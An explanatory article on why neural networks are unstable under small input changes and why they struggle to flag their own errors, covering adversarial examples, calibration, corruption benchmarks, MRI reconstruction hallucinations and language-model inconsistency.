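# Why neural networks are unstable, and why AI systems struggle to detect their own mistakes

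## What does it mean for a network to be unstable, or to know it is wrong?

Neural networks are the learned computer models behind most current artificial intelligence, including image classifiers, medical-imaging software and chatbots. A network that does well on ordinary inputs can still be what mathematicians call unstable, meaning that a change to the input too small to matter to a person can completely change the output. It can also assign the same high confidence to a wrong answer as to a right one, so the user gets no warning.

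In March 2022, three mathematicians at Cambridge and Oslo brought both problems to public attention. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) called instability the "Achilles' heel" of modern AI and proved that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it. When the University of Cambridge announced the paper, it also claimed that AI systems often have far more confidence than ability, and that recognising a mistake can be harder for them than producing a correct result. The paper's main text has no theorem about recognising mistakes, so this claim needs separate support. The nearest theorem is in a preprint, *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021). It concerns "exit flags", which are yes-or-no signals of whether a computation has failed.

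Researchers usually study instability and error detection separately. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe preventing a classifier's failures and detecting the remaining ones as two tasks that both aim to avoid silent failure. They found that research on detection alone had split into four fields, each with its own tests.

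### Weights, training and scores

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes the standard construction, in which the basic unit is a neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights and biases are adjustable.

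Training sets them. The developer supplies $m$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$, and chooses a loss function $L$ that measures how far an output is from the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss of the network $f$ over the examples:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The developer ultimately wants a low loss on new inputs. Petersen and Zech write this as the expected loss over a data distribution, which describes how often each kind of input turns up. They assume that the training examples and the new inputs both come from this distribution. The training loss and the expected loss are both averages, so they can be very small even when the network is badly wrong on inputs that are rare or that lie right next to common ones.

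A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into $C$ classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, $z_1$ to $z_C$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+\dots+e^{z_C}}$$

Suppose a photograph gets a score of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax converts these scores to 67%, 24% and 9%. If all three scores double, the answer is still cat, but its share rises to 87%. The shares look like probabilities because they add up to 100%, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers with an 87% share are right 87% of the time. Language models also use softmax, with one class for every word or word fragment that could come next.

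### Measuring instability

A perturbation is a small change to an input that should not change the correct answer. For a greyscale photograph, which is a list of pixel values, say from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes to those values. Two common measures of its size are the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, which is the largest change to any pixel, and the Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which is the ordinary distance between the original and perturbed photographs.

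Two changes to an image can be the same size in one norm and very different sizes in another. In a photograph of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice, gives a Euclidean norm of 1 and a maximum norm of 0.01. Turning a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) also gives a Euclidean norm of 1, but its maximum norm is 1, a hundred times larger. A claim that a network is stable "up to size 0.01" therefore means little unless we know which norm was used.

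A network is unstable if a small change to its input causes a large change in its output. In a classifier, the small change flips the label. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen work on medical imaging, where a network reconstructs a picture from incomplete scanner measurements. Instability there may add a false detail that looks like anatomy. A plausible but false output like this is called a hallucination. Colbrook's *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (2022) points to examples in the results of fastMRI, a competition that Facebook and New York University ran on reconstructing magnetic resonance images.

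The Lipschitz constant puts a number on the worst magnification a function is capable of. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use the textbook definition: a function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$,

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\,\|u-v\|$$

and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest $K$ for which this holds. With $K = 3$, a change of size 0.01 in the input can move the output by at most 0.03. Constants multiply through layers, so ten layers that each at most double a change give an upper bound of 1,024 for the whole network. The true constant may be far lower, since the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches most. In the Euclidean norm the ReLU has constant 1, and softmax, by Luo and colleagues' calculation, has constant ½ (earlier papers gave 1), so in a network built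 this way any magnification has to come from the weights. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, as *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) recalls. That means no known method stays fast as networks grow, and in practice researchers settle for bounds.

A small Lipschitz constant limits instability everywhere, but a large one may not matter in practice, because the steep region may lie among inputs that look like television static and that no camera will produce. Robust accuracy is closer to what a user cares about. It is the share of inputs that a network answers correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. If a classifier has 95% accuracy but 40% robust accuracy at a maximum norm of 0.01, then for 55 of every 100 photographs its answer is correct, but some change of at most 0.01 per pixel would make it wrong. Nobody can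 try every perturbation, so researchers estimate robust accuracy with the strongest attacks they know. The estimate can be too high, because other attacks might succeed where these fail.

It is easy to make a neural network stable, but hard to make one that is both stable and accurate. The 2021 preprint of the Cambridge and Oslo paper, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, gives the example of a "zero network" that outputs zero whatever the input. Perturbing the input never changes its output, but the network is useless.

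### Confidence, calibration and error detection

A system's confidence is the probability of being right that it reports or implies. Every softmax classifier supplies a candidate for this, its highest softmax share. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats that number as the standard baseline for predicting failures. Colbrook told Cambridge's press office that with many systems "there's no way of knowing when they're more confident or less confident", which is too strong if taken literally, at least for classifiers. The more important question is how well the number tracks correctness, which it can do in two separate ways.

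Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad\text{for every } c$$

Of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. A system whose confidence is on average higher than its accuracy is overconfident.

Error detection means telling wrong answers from right ones case by case. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) defines the task as distinguishing incorrect from correct predictions by how their confidence scores rank. The scores can be badly off as long as wrong answers get lower scores than right ones.

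Calibration does not ensure this, because it is a property of groups of predictions. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts 50% heads. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to distinguish two coins with opposite biases. In the second case, 50% is correct for the pair on average but wrong for each coin. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that two weather forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still give 60% and 30% chances of rain for the same day, because each averages over a different set of days.

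Error detection is useful mainly because it lets a system abstain, or decline to answer. The operator sets a confidence threshold. At or above it, the system answers; below it, the system says "I don't know" or, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) describes, passes the case to a human expert. The share of cases the system answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, it also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. Plotting that error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

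Jaeger and colleagues recommend judging systems by the area under this curve, because a method that makes a classifier less accurate can still score higher on a test of ranking alone if the mistakes it adds are easy to spot.

### How the properties come apart

The systems in this table are invented. Each one labels the same 100 photographs, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs. Robust accuracy is measured at some fixed perturbation size.

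| System | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Confidence reported | Calibrated? | Can a threshold separate its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always answers "cat") | 50% | 50% | 50% every time | Yes | No |
| Flat | 80% | 75% | 80% every time | Yes | No |
| Inflated | 80% | 75% | 99% when right, 90% when wrong | No, overconfident | Yes, completely |
| Deflated | 100% | 95% | 80% every time | No, underconfident | It makes none |
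| Brittle | 95% | 2% | 100% on 90 photographs, all right; 50% on 10, of which 5 are right | Yes | Yes, at the cost of 5 right answers |

Constant is the classifier's version of the zero network, and it is perfectly calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) uses a nearly identical example, a model that outputs 0.5 for every cat or dog, to show that calibration alone is not enough. Deflated also comes from a textbook, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), in which a model that is always right reports a confidence of 0.8, implying that a fifth of its answers are wrong.

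Flat is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot single out any of its 20 errors. It answers every question if the threshold is 80% or lower, and none if the threshold is higher. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that calibration "can be cheated" in this way, because a system only has to report its own average accuracy every time.

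Inflated is just as accurate but much worse calibrated, with an average confidence of 97%. Yet keeping only the answers with at least 95% confidence leaves 80, all of them right. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. With enough labelled photographs, an engineer would notice the pattern in Inflated's scores and relabel 99% as 100% and 90% as 0%. No relabelling can help Flat, because its output contains no information about which answers are wrong.

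Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration helps error detection in real networks. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that most calibration techniques harm error detection because they narrow the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The paper replies that calibration can help in certain tasks with suitable techniques.

Brittle matters most for the 2022 claim. On unperturbed photographs it is accurate and calibrated, and a threshold catches all its mistakes, but an attacker can make it fail on 98 of the 100. Its good confidence results come from unperturbed photographs, so they don't show what confidence it would report under attack. A system can therefore detect its errors on ordinary inputs and still be unstable. Flat is fairly stable but cannot detect its own errors. The definitions alone don't establish a link between instability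 and undetected error, so any such link has to be argued for.

### Worst-case and average-case claims

A worst-case claim is about every input in a class, so one counterexample refutes it. An average-case claim is about inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it remains true as long as counterexamples are rare enough. A classifier that fails on one photograph in a million is almost perfect by the average-case standard but fails the worst-case standard.

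A network's stability can depend on the kind of perturbation. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, contrasts random noise, which is unrelated to the network, with adversarial perturbations, which somebody crafts to fool a particular network on a particular input. Networks appear robust to random noise, but the review reports that researchers can find a harmful adversarial perturbation for virtually any input and any network. However, the preprint by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen notes that instabilities can also occur in random cases.

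Of the quantities defined above, accuracy and calibration are average-case, and both depend on the data distribution. A rain forecast calibrated in Bergen may be badly miscalibrated in Cairo. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tuned on and the data it is used on. The Lipschitz constant is worst-case over all inputs. Robust accuracy combines the two by taking the worst perturbation of each input and then averaging over inputs, so even a robust accuracy of 99% leaves some inputs unprotected.

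Cambridge's announcement also mixes average-case and worst-case claims. The claim that AI systems are often overconfident is about the average case, and experiments can confirm or refute it. The theorem about networks that no algorithm can compute is about the worst case, meaning that every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class. An algorithm could still do well on nearly every problem a hospital will ever meet. Similarly, a proof that no checker can judge every answer in a class doesn't rule out a checker that catches 99% of the errors in last year's scans. But that rate may not hold if the hospital buys a different scanner or someone deliberately looks for errors the checker misses.

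## What happens to accurate networks when their input changes slightly?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took networks that labelled images well and looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the networks mislabel it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they report that they found such a change for every network and every image they tried, and that people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. They called these adversarial examples.

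The search starts with an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ that the attacker has picked in advance. It looks for the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and }\ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where $f(x+r)$ is the network's label for the altered image and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximation. An optimisation routine lowered the loss for the wrong label, while a penalty kept $r$ small.

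One target was AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attack made AlexNet label pictures of quite different things as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, so a typical pixel changed by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Random changes did far less damage than tailored ones. One small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, classified all its training images correctly and got only 1.64% of new ones wrong. Tailored perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. In the Euclidean norm, that is about as large as turning two or three pixels from black to white. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of the tailored change,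 caused an error rate of 5%. In one demonstration, noise made the digits hard for a person to read, but half of the answers were still right.

An adversarial example for one network sometimes fooled another. A small digit-recognition network misclassified 20.3% of the images that Szegedy and colleagues had designed to fool a somewhat larger one, while the larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the images designed to fool the small one. Some examples also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

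### High confidence in the wrong label

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ is the right answer. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The method moves every pixel in that direction by the same amount $\epsilon$, so the perturbation has a maximum norm of $\epsilon$. This takes little more computation than running the network once forwards and once backwards.

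They also recorded how confident each network was when it was wrong:

| Network | Images | Change per pixel | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

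A maxout network of this kind misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people read the altered ones easily. A much smaller change was enough on full-size photographs. GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, changed its label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints this well-known picture.

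The last column of the table matters most for error detection. The maxout network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%, so more than half of them must have had a confidence of at least 95%. An operator who accepted every answer at or above that threshold would have accepted most of the errors.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single, nearly invisible pattern that makes a network mislabel most natural photographs, so an attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for each one. The same pattern also works well against other networks.

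### Blur, noise and bad weather

Most of the bad photographs that a network meets in use are not the work of an attacker. They are blurred, dark or badly compressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built what became the standard test for this, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, among them noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The stronger ones are plainly visible, which stretches the idea of a small change, but the right label stays the same. They defined corruption robustness as

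$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

which is the network's accuracy averaged over images $x$ and over corruptions $c$ from a set $C$. An adversarial test asks about the worst change; this is an average-case measure.

To compare networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each one's error on a corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption and averaged the results, with AlexNet set to 100. ResNet-50, a much more accurate successor, scored 76.7. On clean photographs its error rate was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, a ratio of 55 to 100. A good part of the improvement on clean photographs therefore did not carry over to corrupted ones. They also tested networks on short sequences in which, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and found the labels surprisingly unstable even there.

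Scores have since improved a great deal. Meta reports in *DINOv3* (2025) that its image model of that name reaches 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet and scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. Google's SigLIP 2, in the same comparison, is slightly more accurate on clean photographs (89.1%) but clearly worse on corrupted ones (30.0), so accuracy on clean photographs does not reliably predict performance on corrupted ones.

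In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) doubt that such progress shows real robustness. Current models learn from billions of web images, many of which are already blurred, noisy or compressed, so ImageNet-C may only test them on kinds of distortion they have seen before. Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering parts of it with stickers. One large model sorted clean images into 16 classes with 99.8% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. After extra training on these distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%, so the images still contained enough information to classify many more of them correctly.

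In the same study, however, nineteen volunteers classified the distorted images in a laboratory, and the best models were about as accurate as the best volunteer on three of the six distortions and far more accurate on the other three. Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten networks on tests like this. Large drops in accuracy on strange images are therefore weak evidence that networks see worse than people, although the models and the volunteers often misclassified different images.

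How strong a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, with 133 kinds and strengths of image corruption. On one of its two question sets, making the picture much darker lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Mild glass blur, which imitates frosted glass and barely changes the picture, lowered it by 8.1 points. Glass blur was also the corruption on which ResNet-50 had improved least over AlexNet, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that it cuts the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, by 9.4%.

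The largest losses in Saxena and colleagues' tests came from warping and from resampling, which software does whenever it resizes a picture. In its worst setting, Molmo2-8B's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 54.5%. It scored 40% with no picture, so that one corruption removed most of the benefit of seeing the image. Bigger models were not reliably more robust. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL lost up to 29.4 points, compared with up to 26.3 for the 4-billion version.

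But these are the extremes. Under mild corruptions, no model lost more than 10.8 points on this question set, and each model lost a point or less under most of them. Some of the tests also aren't strictly perturbations. Turning a picture upside down did more harm than nearly all the strong corruptions, but it can change the right answer to a question such as "What is on top of the table?"

### Medical scans

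An MRI scanner records frequencies rather than pixels, and software computes the picture from them. Recording fewer frequencies shortens the scan, but many different pictures then fit the same data. The scanner turns the true image $x$ into measurements $y = Ax$, and a reconstruction network $f$ has to return an image $f(y)$ close to $x$. CT scanners pose a similar problem with X-rays. Before neural networks, the leading method was compressed sensing, which searches for a picture that fits the measurements and has a simple description, for example one with few edges.

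Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, put six published networks through a stability test. The paper appeared in the journal PNAS in 2020 and is the main experimental background to the Cambridge and Oslo theorem. For each network they searched for a perturbation $r$ that made

$$\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\| \text{ large while } \|r\| \text{ stayed small.}$$

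They also added small details to the images, such as card suits and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to test whether the reconstructions would keep them. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the reconstructions.

| Network | Scan type and training images | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | MRI, hearts | Severe artefacts | Kept | Better |
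| AUTOMAP | MRI, brains | Severe distortion | Kept | Network can't accept them |
| MRI-VN | MRI, knees | Substantial artefacts | Partly degraded | No better |
| Med 50 | CT, patients | Artefacts, but less unstable than the three above | – | Worse |
| DAGAN | MRI, brains | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Ell 50 | CT, drawings of ellipses | – | Lost | Much worse |

(A dash means that the paper's main text describes no result.)

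No network did well on every test. Deep MRI kept every letter and symbol, although its training images contained none, and was the only one to improve with more data. But tiny perturbations could ruin its output. The largest of the three that Antun and colleagues tried produced a picture that any doctor would reject. The smallest was invisible and produced artefacts that looked physically plausible, which is more dangerous because nobody would have a reason to repeat the scan. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in the brain image faded and then disappeared as the perturbation grew, while the rest of the picture looked like an ordinary noisy scan.

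Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, so its failure to draw letters may be due more to its training data than to instability.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, repeated the tests on Ell 50 and DAGAN and also found that tiny perturbations distorted the output of both. Their paper promotes a hybrid of a neural network and compressed sensing, so they had an interest in showing that each has faults on its own. But their results make it unlikely that Antun and colleagues made a mistake in running these two networks.

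### Are classical methods any more stable?

Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed data to compressed sensing, which performed well. They concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for reconstruction. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because they had searched for perturbations that would fool particular networks but not for any that would fool compressed sensing.

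Genzel, Macdonald and März made a fairer comparison in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* (2020). They searched for the most harmful perturbations of the measurements and compared several standard networks with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that has proofs of robustness, in tests that included real MRI data. The networks had no special defences but were about as robust as the classical method. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel found that small adversarial perturbations harmed classical sparsity-based methods as well as trained networks, and that a change of dataset hurt both to a similar degree.

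Wu and colleagues' images are consistent with this. In one of their brain scans, reconstructed from only 10% of the measurements, compressed sensing garbled the added words about as badly as DAGAN did. They also mention earlier constructed examples in which classical methods smoothed away diseased blood vessels or introduced something resembling a tumour.

The experiments show that some accurate reconstruction networks are badly unstable, but not that networks in general are less stable than the methods they replace. After Genzel and colleagues' results, the claim that networks are "typically" unstable is hard to defend. The attacks are all worst-case tests, so they don't measure how often a hospital's own noise would produce a harmful perturbation by chance. Antun and colleagues accept that large statistical tests might show such artefacts to be rare.

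### False vessels in the fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge comes closer to hospital conditions, because nobody was trying to fool the networks. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers took complete brain scans, discarded three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements, and asked eight groups to reconstruct the images. The complete scans served as the reference. The organisers selected three finalists in each track using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then judged how well the finalists' images showed signs of disease.

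The radiologists noticed hallucinations. *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Colbrook, reproduces three examples from the challenge paper, each from a different team. One network drew a blood vessel that did not exist, perhaps because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft beside a tumour-like mass, and the third added a false vessel or fold in the brain's surface. Some networks also turned an abnormality into normal-looking anatomy, which could hide a disease.

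The three images had SSIM scores of 0.964, 0.938 and 0.938. A review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), concludes that such quality scores failed to capture the hallucinations. SSIM summarises the whole image, and a false vessel occupies very little of it, so a doctor cannot use the score to check whether a particular vessel is real. The score was still somewhat useful, because the radiologists tended to agree with its ranking when it clearly separated two teams.

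These examples are often shown next to the adversarial ones, as in Colbrook's slides, but they are evidence only that networks can produce convincing false details from ordinary scans. They don't show that a small change in the scan caused those details, and we can't estimate an error rate from three pictures.

An extra track of the challenge did test a change in conditions, by giving networks trained on data from Siemens scanners scans from GE and Philips. GE's files left out some surplus measurements that the other two makers' files kept. That difference alone, which no patient or radiologist would have noticed in the scans themselves, made many of the networks useless on GE data until the teams modified them.

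### Why "small" is harder to define for text

With images, a researcher can limit the change to each pixel to 0.01 and be fairly sure that the right answer stays the same. Text has no equivalent limit. "The patient can take aspirin" and "The patient cannot take aspirin" differ by three letters and have opposite meanings, while two sentences with hardly a word in common can mean the same thing. There is also no change smaller than one character. Researchers therefore have to define a harmless change by its meaning rather than by the number of edits. Someone then has to judge whether two versions deserve the same answer, and that judgement can be wrong.

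Changing the layout of a question can change a language model's accuracy, even when the meaning stays the same. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only details such as spacing, capital letters and separators in the examples they gave to language models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* reports accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, a small model of that year. This was the most extreme case in the study, and the model is long out of date.

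*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known study of altered content. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates and swapped the names and numbers to produce many versions of each. All the models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. New numbers change the right answer, so this is not a perturbation in the sense used for images. But someone who understands the method should do about equally well on both versions.

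A second test in the same study fits the definition better. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, the clause mentions that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, though a schoolchild might also suspect that the extra clause had a purpose. These results are for models from 2024. Current models are far better at mathematics and may not lose as much accuracy.

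### When the input does not change at all

A language model can also give different answers to exactly the same question. This is usually deliberate, because the software picks each next word at random, weighted by the softmax probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most probable word, which should produce the same text every time.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which they always pick the most probable next word. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New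 York City". The differences came from rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds up numbers, which changes the last digits of the result. When two words have almost equal probabilities, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything after it can then differ too.

Both birthplaces are correct, so this instability did no harm. It can matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a customer database, because an early difference can change the rest of the task. An agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistent it is. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has the same average as one with a 60% chance on every task, but if each task is attempted eight times, the first agent will succeed every time on 60% of tasks and the second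 on only $0.6^8$, or 1.7%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues measured this in *τ-bench* (2024), in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about 60% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% eight times out of eight. It was much less consistent than the first imaginary agent but much more consistent than the second. Newer agents succeed more often, but you can't tell from a higher success rate on single attempts which of the two they resemble.

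## Why do accurate networks become unstable?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none covers every case. If the cause lies in how developers build or train networks, they can try to remove it, but if it lies in the task, it limits every method, including those that don't use neural networks.

### Many small changes add up

One early suspicion was that deep networks are fragile because they are extremely nonlinear, which lets the output jump between neighbouring inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are fragile because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum.

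Take a score that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other input by 0.01. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but all of them push in the same direction, so the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of their effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.0001 = 0.01$. Both perturbations are the same size in either norm, but the aligned one moves the score 100 times as far.

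The effect of a shift of 1 depends on how much the score normally varies. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score also has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a classifier outputs "yes" above the average score and "no" below it, a shift of 1 can then flip the answer for about 95% of inputs.

This explains why random noise did so little damage in the experiments. It also correctly predicts that purely linear classifiers are fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but developers build them from nearly linear parts such as the ReLU because these make the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the training images, but this hardly helped. The network still misclassified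 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

The number of inputs can't be the whole cause. Suppose we replace every input with four copies, each with a quarter of the original weight. The score stays the same, and an aligned change of 0.01 still moves it by 1, although there are now 40,000 inputs. The effect depends on the total size of the weights relative to the ordinary variation in the score, and training determines that ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can in principle keep its output constant around each training example. So their argument explains how tiny changes can do so much harm once the weights are in place, but not why training produces such weights.

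### Predictive but fragile features

The training loss is the same whether a network gets its answers right by using a dog's ears or a faint texture that nobody can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the right class on average:

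$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A feature can pass the first test and fail the second. A classifier that uses many such features will be accurate and unstable.

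*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described an invented task in which this has to happen. One strong feature equals the right class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each of many weak features, say 10,000, is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.05 towards the right class.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign is right only 52% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the shift at 0.05. The shift is then five standard deviations, so the average has the wrong sign only about once in 3.5 million inputs, which makes it a far better guide than the strong feature. If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.1 towards the wrong class, the shift becomes 0.05 in the wrong direction, and the average is wrong as reliably as it was right before.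 The same attack on the strong feature only changes it from 1 to 0.9, so its sign stays the same.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The reasoning is short:

- In 5% of cases the strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it has to side with the weak features in at least four fifths of them.
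- After the attack, the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature look just like those cases, because the strong feature points one way and the weak ones the other.
- The classifier sides with the weak features again, this time wrongly, in at least four fifths of them. At most a fifth of 95% remains, which is 19%.

Changing the training goal would help, but more data wouldn't, because even the most accurate possible classifier for this task is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues show that a standard linear method gets over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while the same method trained against the attacker uses only the strong feature and gets 95% on both. They found a similar pattern on real MNIST digits, where an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the right answer. Letting it use more of these weak features raised its accuracy and lowered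 its robustness.

The best evidence that deep networks do the same comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a new label at random, added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that label, and stored the altered photograph with the new label. A dog might be stored as a cat, for example, so nearly every picture looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

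The network can't have learned this from anything a person would recognise, because the visible dog had no connection with the label. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In a harder version, every dog received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would have led the network to the wrong class. The new network was still right about 44% of the time. The finding also explains why an adversarial example for one network often fools another, because both have probably learned the same fragile patterns.

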